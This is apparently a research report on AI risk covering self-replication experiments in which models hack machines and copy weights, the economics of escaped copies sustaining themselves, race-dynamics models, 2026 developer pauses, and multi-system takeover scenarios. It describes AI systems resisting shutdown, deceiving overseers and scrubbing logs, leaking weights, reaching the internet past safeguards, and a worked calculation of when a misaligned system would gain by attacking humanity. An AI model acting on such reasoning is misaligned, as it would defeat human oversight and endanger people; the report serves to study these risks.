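### Could escaped copies keep themselves running?

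A population of escaped copies that can replace lost ones and get its own hardware is harder to eliminate than a single copy, which lasts only until somebody finds the computer it runs on. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, credit METR with introducing the concept of this threat in 2024 under the name "rogue replication", meaning agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown.

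Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, state two conditions for such a population. It must pay its way, so over some period its expected income must at least cover its costs:

E[R] ≥ C

Here R is revenue, and C includes computing, storage, paid services, transaction fees and the cost of failed attempts. New copies must also start faster than people take old ones down:

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

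where λ is the number of events per unit of time. An agent that meets only the first condition may have plenty of money and still disappear when a hosting company closes its account.

The UK AI Security Institute has tested some of the skills a model would need to replicate on its own, such as passing a bank's identity checks and buying computing power. It used 11 simplified tasks in a closed environment, with simulated versions of some outside services. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60%. The models were better at getting money and computing power than at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. The institute says that a model that fails at these skills probably can't replicate on its own, but that succeeding at each one separately doesn't prove it can.

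Air and colleagues tested the whole sequence in May 2026. They told open-weight models from the Chinese Qwen family to break into a second computer, copy themselves to it and start the copy. The larger Qwen3.5 model refused in 77 runs and succeeded in 9 of the other 47, or 19%. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, or 33%, and needed only one data-centre chip. In a longer test, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself through three further machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. The four machines were on three continents.

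Closed models improved quickly at the same job. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. But these models were copying Qwen's weights, because they had no access to their own. A closed model must steal its weights from its developer before it can copy itself. An open-weight model can skip this step, and in a few runs the agents downloaded Qwen from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the first machine.

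The target computers were much easier to break into than real ones. Each had one simple flaw and no active defences, and the researchers gave the agents its address, though the agents had to find the flaw themselves. On the internet, an agent would have to find machines that are badly protected and have enough graphics chips, and there are few of these. At a success rate of 6%, which the larger Qwen model had on its third machine, a copy would have to find about 17 suitable targets before being shut down just to replace itself. At 33%, it would need three. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies typically take ten days to notice an intruder, so finding targets is probably a bigger obstacle than time.

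Renting hardware avoids this search but costs money. The chip that Qwen3.6-27B needs rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six agents $600 each and let them try to keep themselves running on the real internet. None earned enough to keep going, so in May the researchers began paying a basic income of $15 a day. In June, on the project's 85th day, one agent sold a book of its essays for $5, the first money any of them had earned on its own. That would have paid for two and a half to five hours of the chip.

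Sign-up forms and phone checks are designed for human users, so some of the difficulty came from the websites rather than the agents. Masumori and colleagues also found that the agents were much worse at looking for useful work than at doing assigned work.

The AI Village, a project in which agents with their own computers pursue shared goals online, has had similar results. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that agents raised $2,000 for charity with help from people in a chat, and later made $200 selling merchandise without that help. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) reports that newer agents made better websites and a promotional video, but their fundraiser did worse than the one in 2025. People could no longer join the chat, and a fundraiser run by AI had lost some of its novelty, so the models may not have caused the worse result.

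These experiments tested honest work. An agent that stole money, or used hacked computers as Qwen did, would have lower costs and wouldn't need customers. But it would also give the police and the owners of those computers a reason to look for it.

The results fall far short of a large population. In one forecast, a rogue-replication version of the *AI 2027* scenario, the first such agents appear in mid-2026 after an open release and grow to about 100,000 copies by November, most of which exist to make money. In the real June 2026, Masumori and colleagues' agents still depended on an allowance. By the rough estimate given earlier, the chips from one large training run could operate 6 million copies, about 60 times as many as in the forecast.

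A model also needs a reason to replicate. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts to replicate in its tests. Air and colleagues cite another experiment in which more than half of the models tried to copy themselves when they controlled a group of machines and came under operational pressure. People can also give a model a reason. Masumori and colleagues deleted a standing instruction telling their agents not to seek self-preservation, replication or power, and relabelled them as artificial life. The agents then did much more without being asked, although the researchers also changed other things.

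So far, Masumori and colleagues have not seen their agents try to escape control. Most of the agents ran on closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and those companies could have cut off their access. Only one agent used a model on local hardware, which no AI company could have cut off.

### The case for publishing

Openness also helps people find misalignment. Researchers outside the companies can examine an open-weight model's internal workings, retrain it and repeat one another's experiments. Much of the work on how traits pass between models used Qwen and Llama for this reason. Casper and colleagues mention independent safety research on DeepSeek R1, which was close to the frontier when it came out. The 2025 International AI Safety Report says that developers of closed models often adopt safety techniques that others first worked out on open-weight models.

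Public weights also give defenders a model that nobody can withdraw. Anthropic chose who could use Claude Mythos Preview to look for software flaws, and a small hospital or a foreign government might not have been given access. An open-weight model would be weaker, but the hospital could run it on its private data and change it as needed. Without open models, a few companies would decide who may use advanced AI, and a fault in one of their models could affect everyone who depended on it.

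*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting publication misses the main weakness, because fine-tuning can also remove safeguards from closed models whose developers sell fine-tuning as a service. Researchers have removed safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo this way. The point is fair, but a closed developer still has more ways to respond than one that has published its weights. It can inspect the fine-tuning data, watch how customers use the altered model and switch it off.

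Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose keeping the weights of the most capable models away from terrorists and hostile states. They also compare AI chips to uranium and want governments to know where the advanced ones are. Tracking chips could also help against escaped AI, since even a model with public weights needs chips to run on.

Casper and colleagues recommend releasing a model in stages, with the weights kept private at first, so that the developer can watch for unexpected behaviour while it can still withdraw the model. This seems clearly better than immediate publication if misalignment is the worry. Publication can't be undone, and a developer gives up very little by waiting, even though a few months of supervised use won't reveal every hidden flaw.

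### Using the months before the open version

Refusing to publish a model's weights mostly delays the release of equally capable ones. The cost of reaching any given level of capability has fallen quickly, so more and more developers can afford it, and eventually one of them will release the weights. The UK AI Security Institute calls this delay an adaptation buffer. Its report is about human attackers, but the idea applies equally to an escaped model that breaks into computers.

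Suppose a closed model gains the ability to find a new class of software flaws in April, and an open-weight model gains it in November. Defenders have seven months to find those flaws with the closed model and repair them. If they fix a quarter of the remaining flaws each month, 13% are left by November (0.75⁷). An escaped open-weight model would then have far fewer of these flaws to exploit.

Some organisations used the time in 2026, most visibly through Project Glasswing. At the invented rate of repair above, about 17,000 of the 129,000 flaws that its participants had verified by July would still be open after seven months. Open-weight models were six to seven months behind on hacking, so a rough equivalent of the April model might have been due at about the same time. Many other organisations were slow to install patches, and some rushed repairs apparently caused outages. The buffer was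 useful but probably too short for the slowest defenders.

There is much less evidence of preparation against self-sustaining populations. Cloud companies could use the months to check who is renting their chips, and banks could make it harder for software to open an account. These checks would need regular testing because models have been getting better at passing them.

Research on a closed model's alignment may not carry over as well to the open-weight model that arrives seven months later, which has had different training and may have different faults. A flaw fixed in Linux, by contrast, stays fixed whichever model looks for it. The buffer also starts only when outside defenders can use the stronger model or learn what it can do. If a company keeps a model secret for five of those seven months, everyone else has two months to prepare.

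## Does close competition leave less time for safety?

A developer with a year's lead can spend six months testing a new model and still release it first. If the lead is only seven weeks and the developer tests for two months, a rival will probably release a comparable model first, perhaps after less careful testing. Close competition may therefore make a single dominant system less likely while making each competing system more dangerous.

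### How a race cuts into safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this worry into a simple model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

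Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is 0.2 ahead, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than 0.4, which gives it almost a 40% chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.3 to the follower (0.6 × 0.5), so it cuts its precautions and wins. To stay in front, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.4. The follower would then have to go below 0.2 to win, but letting the leader win is already worth 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5), so the follower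 has nothing to gain and the leader wins with a 60% chance of disaster.

The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.5 would allow complete safety, while a lead of 0.1 would leave an 80% chance of disaster.

The lead is random in the full model, because each team's capability is. With µ = 1, the formulas give these overall chances of disaster:

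| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

More teams and more hostility between them both raise the risk. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk also rises when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. A team without this knowledge can't tell whether cutting precautions would change the result.

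The risk falls if µ is large, because skill then matters more than recklessness. When µ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is about 3% with two teams and 1% with five. Extra teams help here because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. Teams could also reduce enmity by sharing the rewards. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to developers that promise to share very large profits.

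The model probably overstates the pressure on companies in 2026, because it assumes the race ends once somebody wins. First place in the general rankings has changed hands many times, and the companies that lost it stayed in business. But the model also leaves out what the losers do afterwards. If the follower finishes seven weeks later with fewer precautions, it could still cause the disaster that the leader took care to avoid.

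### When companies have a reason to slow down

Real companies can also watch one another and change course, which the 2013 model doesn't allow. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, where 1 is the fastest possible speed of AI development. Whenever the better AI is beyond what safety research can handle, there is a risk λ of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's AI improves.

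In the simplest version, where λ stays the same however far AI gets ahead of safety, the result depends on two thresholds:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing (keeping AI level with safety research) can last.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last, but a race in which both always go at full speed can't.

If α is 0.5, β is 0.3, and safety research moves at 0.6 of full speed, the thresholds are 0.08 and 0.2. The firms race at any risk below about 8% a year, a level most people would consider far too high. They tolerate it because in this model they lose only their profits in a disaster. If safety research speeds up to 0.8, the thresholds fall to 0.04 and 0.1, so a firm has a reason to slow down at a lower level of risk.

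Between the thresholds, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects from its rival. Both firms would be better off if both paced, but a firm that slows down while its rival always races only loses its lead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has a similar middle range. In its game, two players who always develop safely get 59 points each. A player who is always unsafe against a safe one gets 121.6, unless a disaster leaves it with nothing. With a 40% chance of disaster, the unsafe player averages about 73 points, so mutual safety doesn't last. With a 60% chance, the average is about 49, so two safe players have no reason to change. Two unsafe players don't either, because a player who is safe alone gets only 5.4. The experiment found that falling behind drives unsafe development.

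Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about secrecy. If firms can hide new models for a while, one of them can pretend to pace and build up a lead before the other notices. If the risk is 10% a year and future profits are discounted by 30% a year, as in the first set of numbers above, pacing can last only if new models stay hidden for less than about a year. If the risk is 9%, the limit is about six months. The two results are compatible because knowing that a rival is close makes a team less careful if it can't respond in any other way, while knowing that a rival has slowed down makes it safer to slow down too. The AI companies of 2026 can respond to each other, so Fudenberg and Koh's result seems more relevant to them, and their unreleased models are an obstacle to pacing.

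### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. Semafor reported that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The median lead is seven weeks, so that exception could apply nearly all the time.

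But companies did pause some training. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August and postponed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake, but acknowledged that the comparison is flawed because the AI companies had no formal agreement.

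OpenAI paused again in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the pause covered training and evaluation of most of OpenAI's capable models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra gives a rough idea of what a developer loses by holding a model back. Its successor came out on 17 November, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a new model, depending on when in October Astra was due. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account, counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of these ranks first on Artificial Analysis's index of coding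 agents.

Several industry leaders called for a slower pace. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer and that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up. Fudenberg and Koh list Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk among those who supported him. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools for pacing. Even so, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new frontier models between 9 and 18 November.

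Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that on 30 November Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model until at least January. No incident had prompted the delay. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model gets its basic abilities. The delay is at least six weeks, which is nearly as long as a leading developer's typical lead. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called it "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

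According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It had also fixed over 18,000 internal security flaws and begun training sensitive models on isolated computers, where their weights are harder to steal. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* says Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

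Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose 16% that day, according to UA.News' Chinese edition, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, though a broker also recommended them and they joined an MSCI index the same day. OpenAI responded within hours by proposing shared limits rather than a matching delay.

Close competitors do sometimes slow down, but the August pauses lasted only weeks, and Anthropic's delay is so far no longer than a typical lead. Most of the pauses followed an incident at the company that paused, when the danger to its own business was obvious. Competition in 2026 seems to have shortened pauses more than it prevented them.

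Some people doubt that slowing down gains much safety. *Against racing to AGI* sets out their argument, though the paper itself opposes racing. Researchers learn most about controlling powerful AI by studying powerful AI, and better models can help with the research, so slower AI progress may also slow safety research. This is a good objection to stopping for many years at a low level of capability, but it is less convincing against a delay like Anthropic's, since the company can still study its strongest existing models.

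### Slowing down together

Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model to improve the capabilities of future ones, although safety work can go ahead. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. If a leader that is seven weeks ahead waits 60 days and its follower doesn't wait, the follower will be using a comparable model for research 11 days before the leader does. If both wait 60 days, the leader stays seven weeks ahead.

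OpenAI makes a similar case for common rules. Its plan, as described in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, would require developers to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each of a series of capability levels. The first level would depend on whether people could still monitor what a model was doing.

An agreement between competing AI companies to slow down could count as an illegal cartel, and UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. Amodei wants a regulator that could block dangerous models. OpenAI has not explained what role the government should have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

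Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that protect them from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that if rules applied only to frontier developers, which can afford plenty of lawyers, those companies would end up writing the rules and shutting others out. He also complained that Amodei had said nothing about how to hold the regulator accountable. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, but he would let the regulator decide which companies count as frontier developers. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI runs on, also disagrees that the industry needs to slow down.

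Anthropic says it competes at the frontier partly to show other companies that responsible practices are possible. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that competing there also encourages the others to race, and that a company could set the same example from second place.

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, whose models have been about seven months behind on average. A waiting period of two or three months could use up much of the American lead, especially if it applied to every new generation of models. How much this matters depends on what China wants. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it to start.

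### One project or many?

A more drastic way to gain time would be to merge the competing projects. Forethought, a research organisation, put the question in the title of an essay, *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people can.)

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. In their model, a merger can raise the leading team's safety level by widening its lead. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and enmity is 0.5. The leader is 0.1 ahead, so its safety level is 0.2. If the top two merge and their combined capability is still 0.9, the lead grows to 0.4 and the safety level to 0.8, so the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 20%. A merger of the leading American companies would have a similar effect, since their nearest rivals would be about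 seven months behind instead of seven weeks. It could also end the pressure to release a product before a competitor does.

But a merger may also make the remaining rivals more hostile. If enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, the merged team's safety level is only 0.4, and the chance of disaster returns to 60%. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) explain why a national project might have this effect. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If China believes this too, it has a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman add that the advantage would be decisive only if AI improved extremely fast, which is also when developers are most likely to lose control.

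Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint to racing and races only if it expects the other to. For example, if mutual restraint is worth 4 to each state, racing alone 3, both racing 2, and holding back alone 0, a state should hold back when it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Inspections could provide that confidence, and they expect inspections to work because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That looks doubtful after 2026, when the most advanced models came from companies that also sold AI to ordinary customers.

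Even a project that kept control of its AI could endanger its own country. Katzke and Futerman warn that a system powerful enough to defeat other states would give the people who control it unprecedented power at home, probably too much for democratic checks to contain. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, some of whom might refuse an order. If AI did that work, a few people could seize power without human soldiers and officials. If several companies had comparable systems, anyone attempting this would at least have to contend with the other companies first.

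One merged project would also bring back much of the classic takeover scenario. The project would be far ahead of everyone else, and probably secret if its leaders feared spies and saboteurs. If its AI turned out to be misaligned, nobody outside would have a near-peer model that could help detect or resist it, or that people might rely on instead.

Companies could get some of the benefits of a merger without merging. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims, which would reduce enmity and keep the projects separate. A merged project would be safer only if it spent its seven months on testing. If a government had created it to beat China, its managers might use the time to get further ahead.

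## What does a catastrophe with many systems look like?

Merging the leading projects would bring back the classic single-system takeover scenario. If developers stay separate and close in capability, a catastrophe would have to happen some other way, and researchers have described several.

Takeover scenarios differ mainly in whether AI's abilities jump suddenly or grow over years, whether one system takes control or many do, and what goals the systems have. In Yudkowsky and Bostrom's scenario, abilities jump suddenly and one system takes control. In Kokotajlo's 2019 argument, one system also takes control, but after a slow takeoff. Scenarios with many systems can also be fast or slow.

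A system can end up with the wrong goal because its developers reward the wrong thing, such as fewer reported crimes when they want fewer crimes. Even if they reward the right thing, the system can end up with a different goal, such as avoiding shutdown, and behave well only while that serves its goal. The kind of mistake affects how much warning people get. A system whose only goal is factory output would probably cause visible accidents early on. A system whose goal is to make the world look good to people has a reason to prevent accidents they would see. Once it is capable enough, faking the evidence may be easier for it than improving the world.

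In a 2021 survey, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked leading AI safety and governance researchers what would probably have caused an existential catastrophe from AI, if one happened. On average, the researchers gave 34% to two scenarios by Christiano in which many widely used systems gain influence, more than twice the 16% they gave to a single superintelligence. They gave 26% to war and misuse together, and 25% to everything else.

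### Rivals that make a deal

In *AI 2027*, a company called OpenBrain dominates the American AI industry, and its best model, Agent-4, turns out to be misaligned. OpenBrain shuts it down in one ending and keeps using it in the other, where AI eventually kills almost everyone. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from the same team, keeps the dates but adds two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind OpenBrain.

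In this version, OpenBrain's researchers find signs in September 2027 that Agent-4 is deceiving them. Agent-4 expects to be shut down, and it uses its role in the company's security to let Chinese hackers steal its weights. The leading Chinese model, Deep-1, gets the job of studying the stolen weights, but it is misaligned too. The two models cooperate and mix hundreds of thousands of their copies throughout the Chinese company, so that neither can easily do without the other.

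A leaked memo then alarms the American public. The government has Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, test each other for hidden goals. Elara-3 is mostly aligned and correctly suspects Agent-4, but Agent-4 has already removed the clearest evidence from its own logs and points out anything suspicious in Elara-3's. The experts can't be sure which model to believe. The president orders Agent-4 shut down anyway and later moves most of OpenBrain's chips to Elaris.

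Agent-4 has already copied itself to other computers. It publishes its weights and offers its services to dozens of governments as protection against American domination. More than a dozen countries start using it, including Russia, Iran, India and Brazil, even though the United States offers a share of its computing power to countries that accept inspections. Within weeks, Agent-4 controls weapons in some countries and has secretly got into military software in others. But Agent-4 and its Chinese ally, now called Deep-2, estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over, and Elara-3 will soon be far stronger than either of them.

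Deep-2 and Agent-4 try to push the world into a war. When an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre and the United States responds with restraint, they offer Elara-3 a settlement. Deep-2 will get half of space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 the last quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. Publicly, the countries sign an arms-control treaty and shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. Factories then make chips that can run only a new system, Consensus-1. The three AIs design it to enforce both the treaty and the division of space, but they tell only the top of the American government about the division.

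By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips. Humanity survives and settles other galaxies, but it has permanently lost three-quarters of space. China's leaders also lose power, because their AI traded away their interests in a deal they knew nothing about. The two misaligned systems together got most of what a takeover would have given them, though neither came close to taking over.

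This ending can't be attributed to competition alone. Agent-4 resists shutdown here, but in *AI 2027* it accepts shutdown, which Kokotajlo now considers a flaw in that story. The new scenario also assumes that alignment is slightly easier, the American government is more competent, and AI is better at persuasion. To isolate the effect of competition, the team would also need a version with close rivals and an Agent-4 that accepts shutdown, and another with a dominant OpenBrain and an Agent-4 that resists.

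Competition seems to help in some ways. When the government shuts down Agent-4, it can turn to Elara-3. If OpenBrain had been dominant, the only fallback would have been its previous model, which the tests suggest may also be misaligned. Competition also puts powerful models on the market sooner. After one of NeuroMorph's models removes a safety check from hospital software and four patients die, the public and the government take later warnings more seriously. Rushing to compete should make things worse, but the scenario's main author gives this little weight because OpenBrain was already spending only 3% of its computing power on alignment in *AI 2027*.

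The least convincing part is how quickly governments hand over their weapons. Only 29 days pass between Agent-4 publishing its weights and the drone attack, and the United States has already declared the model probably misaligned. Governments could conceivably still accept its help. Indigenous leaders in North America sometimes asked the British or French for help against local enemies, even though they knew the Europeans threatened their independence. But it took far longer than a month for those alliances to lead to the loss of their land.

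The settlement is also generous to the two misaligned systems, giving them 75% of the territory when fighting would give them a 10% chance of getting everything. If the United States would otherwise win the war, and only territory mattered, accepting a quarter would make sense for it only if the war destroyed more than about 72% of the value of victory (0.9 × 0.28 ≈ 0.25). The deal makes more sense if people care much more about surviving on Earth than about owning distant galaxies. Kokotajlo thinks the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or there might have been a world war. The scenario's main author thinks the treaty could also have collapsed, and he let it hold largely because that version was easier to work out.

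### Attacking before it is too late

Agent-4 and Deep-2 were getting stronger, but more slowly than a rival. A system without an ally could face the same problem, and its best chance might be to attack immediately, even at poor odds.

Suppose a misaligned system has a probability P of defeating humanity if it attacks now. Suppose also that N comparable systems, including this one, then fight over the result, and each is equally likely to win. The attacker's chance of ending up in control is

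P / N

Waiting raises P because the system learns and gathers resources, but it also raises N because developers keep building more systems. The table starts with four systems (N) and a 1% chance of defeating humanity (P), and its growth rates are invented.

| Years waited | Chance of final control if P doubles each year and N grows by 50% | Chance of final control if P grows by 50% each year and N doubles |
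|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 2 | 0.44% | 0.14% |
| 4 | 0.79% | 0.08% |
| 6 | 1.40% | 0.04% |

A system that improves quickly should wait until it can hardly improve its chances any further, then attack before more rivals appear. One that improves slowly should attack at once, whether it starts with a 10% or a 0.001% chance of defeating humanity, because whether waiting helps depends only on the growth rates. Weak systems would therefore be the most likely to make desperate attempts.

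A system's next rival may come from its own developer. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. If a new version has different goals, the old one may have only a few weeks to act before people stop using it.

But the argument holds only if a system prefers a tiny chance of control to every alternative. If it values continuing its ordinary work even 1% as much as complete victory, it shouldn't attack in any of the table's cases except the one where it has improved quickly for six years. It may also have better options. Agent-4 first tries to steer OpenBrain's research so that later models will share its goals, and a model that could do this would have little reason to fear replacement. Agent-4 later makes a deal when it has a 10% chance of winning. Dividing by N also assumes that the systems can't share control, but rivals with different goals might.

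If weak systems kept making desperate attempts to take over, people would see many failures before a strong system was ready, perhaps including attempts to escape or to sabotage a newer version. Suppose 100 systems each make one attempt with a 1% chance of success. If that chance stays the same, there is about a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If people learn enough from the first five failures to cut the chance of each later attempt to 0.1%, the total risk falls to about 14%.

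These warnings might also mislead people. A system that fears its rivals could arrange for one of them to make a clumsy attack, so that governments restrict new models while the system behind the attack, which seems safe, stays in use. Defences that stop weak systems also may not stop strong ones, as Harms argued with his asteroid comparison. The break-ins of 2026 don't settle whether such attempts are likely, because the models involved were trying to pass tests, not to avoid being overtaken.

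### Many systems fail together

Systems could also take control without any of them having planned a takeover, as Christiano describes in the second part of *What failure looks like*. Training tries out a huge number of possible behaviours and keeps the ones that score well. A system that seeks influence will score well too, because good scores get people to use and trust it. If testers then give more responsibility to systems that seem honest and helpful, a system seeking influence has every reason to appear that way.

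Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce systems like this, though he finds it very plausible that it would happen by default. This is the most uncertain step in his account. OpenAI found that its own training had rewarded agents for passing messages to each other, so training can encourage habits nobody asked for. But passing messages to get through a test is very different from wanting influence for its own sake.

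At first, influence-seeking systems do useful work and give good advice. From time to time, one fails badly. An automated company might run off with the money, or a police system might start seizing property to avoid being shut down. People know about the general danger but can't tell how widespread it is, and dealing with it is expensive, so they wait for a clear warning. If they are good at catching small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would serve as that warning.

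Then there is a crisis, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems break down, which puts others in conditions they never met in training, and some of those fail too. While society was working normally, the influence-seekers could best keep their position by obeying. Once society may not recover, each of them does better by taking control of whatever it can reach. They don't need to agree on a plan, since they are all reacting to the same collapse. Afterward, people have to rebuild among capable systems that they probably can't get rid of.

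It would be very hard to predict how far a failure would spread. Suppose 100 systems are running and a crisis knocks out one of them. A second system will fail once one has failed, a third once two have failed, and so on until all 100 have failed. But if the second system fails only after two others have, the failures stop at the first. The two groups differ in only one system, so testing a typical system from each would not show which group was in danger.

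Flaws shared across systems could also make a failure look like success. According to the Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness*, one unusual input can lead a group of similar agents to the same wrong conclusion. All the agents are confident and none reports a problem, so the person supervising them sees agreement.

Wars between automated defences could spread in a similar way, even if no system seeks influence. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, imagines two countries whose systems monitor each other's weapons and are set to retaliate automatically with full force. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that isn't happening, and the resulting war kills everyone. Requiring people to approve retaliation doesn't necessarily prevent this if they have orders to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack.

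The best defence against a joint failure is to be able to run essential services without AI. Hospitals keep generators for power cuts, and a water company could likewise keep staff who know how to work the pumps. With such backups, people might recover from a collapse of automated systems rather than permanently lose control. But the backups have to be large enough for everything to fail at once, and paying for spare staff puts a company at a cost disadvantage to those that don't. Regulators would probably have to require backups, because companies in Christiano's scenario have little reason to pay for them before the crisis.

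### Losing control without a coup

People could also lose control gradually while most systems do roughly what they were built for. Critch tells several versions of this story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In one, the Production Web, companies begin using AI to help their managers. It works so well that managers can hand over nearly all their work to it, and companies that don't fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another because they can make deals much faster than people can. Eventually they can supply themselves with everything they need.

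At first, people live well, because the companies sell them plenty of cheap goods and give their former workers generous payments. Regulators can no longer follow what the companies are doing, and with prices so low, it is hard to prove in court that they are harming consumers. By the time people agree that the companies are working against their long-term interests, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

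Critch then changes the details. In one version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks and governments try harder to keep up, but countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones. The result is the same each time, because competition favours whoever automates the most. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If you distract one person, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so it may be easier to change the whole group's mind. Similarly, correcting or closing one company might achieve little if another takes its place. Critch wants AI systems that strongly object to harming humanity, but he also wants rules that reduce the pressure to compete.

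The story doesn't fully explain why the companies stop serving their owners. A company run by an obedient AI could automate just as thoroughly as its competitors and still give its profits to its shareholders. If oxygen became scarce, the shareholders would want to spend their money on it, and keeping everyone alive should cost a tiny fraction of what such a rich economy produces. The story therefore works only if the systems are misaligned or the owners fail to make a bargain they would all prefer. Owners do sometimes fail in this way. A company can raise the value of its shares by polluting the river its shareholders drink from, and each board may let its AI make decisions too fast for anyone to check because the other boards have done so. But using up the oxygen would be a far more extreme failure than ordinary pollution.

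*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) better explains how people could lose their influence. People influence society deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because companies and governments need them. In the United States, consumers do about 70% of the spending in the economy, and workers receive about 60% of the income. If AI does the work, companies no longer need to attract workers and governments no longer depend on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions could then drift away from what people want, even if each AI system did as its user asked.

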